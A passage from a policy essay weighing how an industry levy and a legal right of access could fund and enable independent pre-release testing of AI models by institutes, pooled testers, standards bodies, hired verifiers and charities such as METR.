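The law would have to define which revenue the levy covers. Alphabet's total revenue was about $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising, so a levy on all of it would cost the company $400 million. If the levy covered only revenue from AI, someone would have to decide how much of Google Search's revenue counts. Press reports put the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at tens of billions of dollars a year each, but these figures are unaudited and are usually run rates, which project a short period's revenue over a whole year. A levy should use audited accounts instead.

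At $4 million for a campaign of 20 illustrative tests, $100 million would pay for 25 campaigns if it were spent on nothing else. If half the money went to salaries and other costs, the rest would pay for 12 campaigns, enough to test half the models in the example with six developers.

Even a levy that grows with the industry may not keep up with the cost of testing. Suppose the industry's revenue doubles in a year and the cost of a campaign triples, which is the low end of the trend that Gundlach and colleagues found. The levy would then raise $200 million, enough for 16 campaigns at $12 million each, down from 25.

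Most of the levy money spent on computing would also go back to the developers who paid it, because testers would use it to buy tokens from them. It would be more efficient to make each developer provide the computing for tests of its own models. The levy could then pay for what developers shouldn't control, such as salaries, expert graders and separate machines for reading transcripts.

At $300,000 a person, $100 million would pay for about 330 people, roughly as many as the "few hundred" who now do this work full time at specialised non-profits and government institutes. Finding that many qualified people would take years. If developers provided the computing free, the law would also have to set how much they must provide, or testers would again have to accept whatever a company chose to give.

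### What a legal right of access would change

A legal right to "appropriate" access would leave most of these disputes unsettled. A more useful law would specify the access, for example to both the public and helpful-only versions of a model, for 20 business days, at 20 million tokens a minute. It would also limit what the developer may record about the tests and let an independent official settle disagreements quickly. A regulator could update the numbers each year, since any fixed amount of computing would soon be too small.

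Such a right would most improve testing by a government institute. UK AISI already has staff, money and machines, and mainly lacks the power to insist on seeing a model. The European Commission has that power for investigations, so the right would help there by extending it to routine tests before release. But developers' engineers now help testers with faults and questions, and if access were compulsory, they might do only what the law requires.

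A neutral pool would gain almost as much. With a compulsory levy, its testers would not depend on the companies for money, and the right of access would prevent a developer from paying in full but then supplying a slow connection. Neither measure works well alone, because testers with money but no right of access could test only the models that developers chose to provide, and testers with access but no secure income would still have to worry about which companies might leave the pool.

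The effect of a right of access on an industry standards body depends on who controls the body. It would stop a member company from obstructing the body's tests, but not from threatening to withdraw its money. Legislators would also be unlikely to give SAFA, as planned, the power to demand unreleased models, because the government would not supervise it. A body more like FINRA could hold that power because it would answer to a public agency.

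The right would change least for a verifier that the developer hires. A developer that wants a report already has a reason to let the verifier use the model, and the verifier would still want to be hired again. The main benefit would be indirect, because another tester that could demand the same access could repeat some of the verifier's tests and expose a lenient report.

Evaluators funded by donations would benefit a great deal if the law covered them. METR wouldn't have to worry that a company might not invite it back after a harsh report, and donors' money would go further if developers had to supply the computing. But no sensible law would let every charity demand a model that might help someone make a weapon, so the government would have to decide which evaluators were competent and secure enough. METR would then depend less on the companies' goodwill and more on keeping the government's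 approval.
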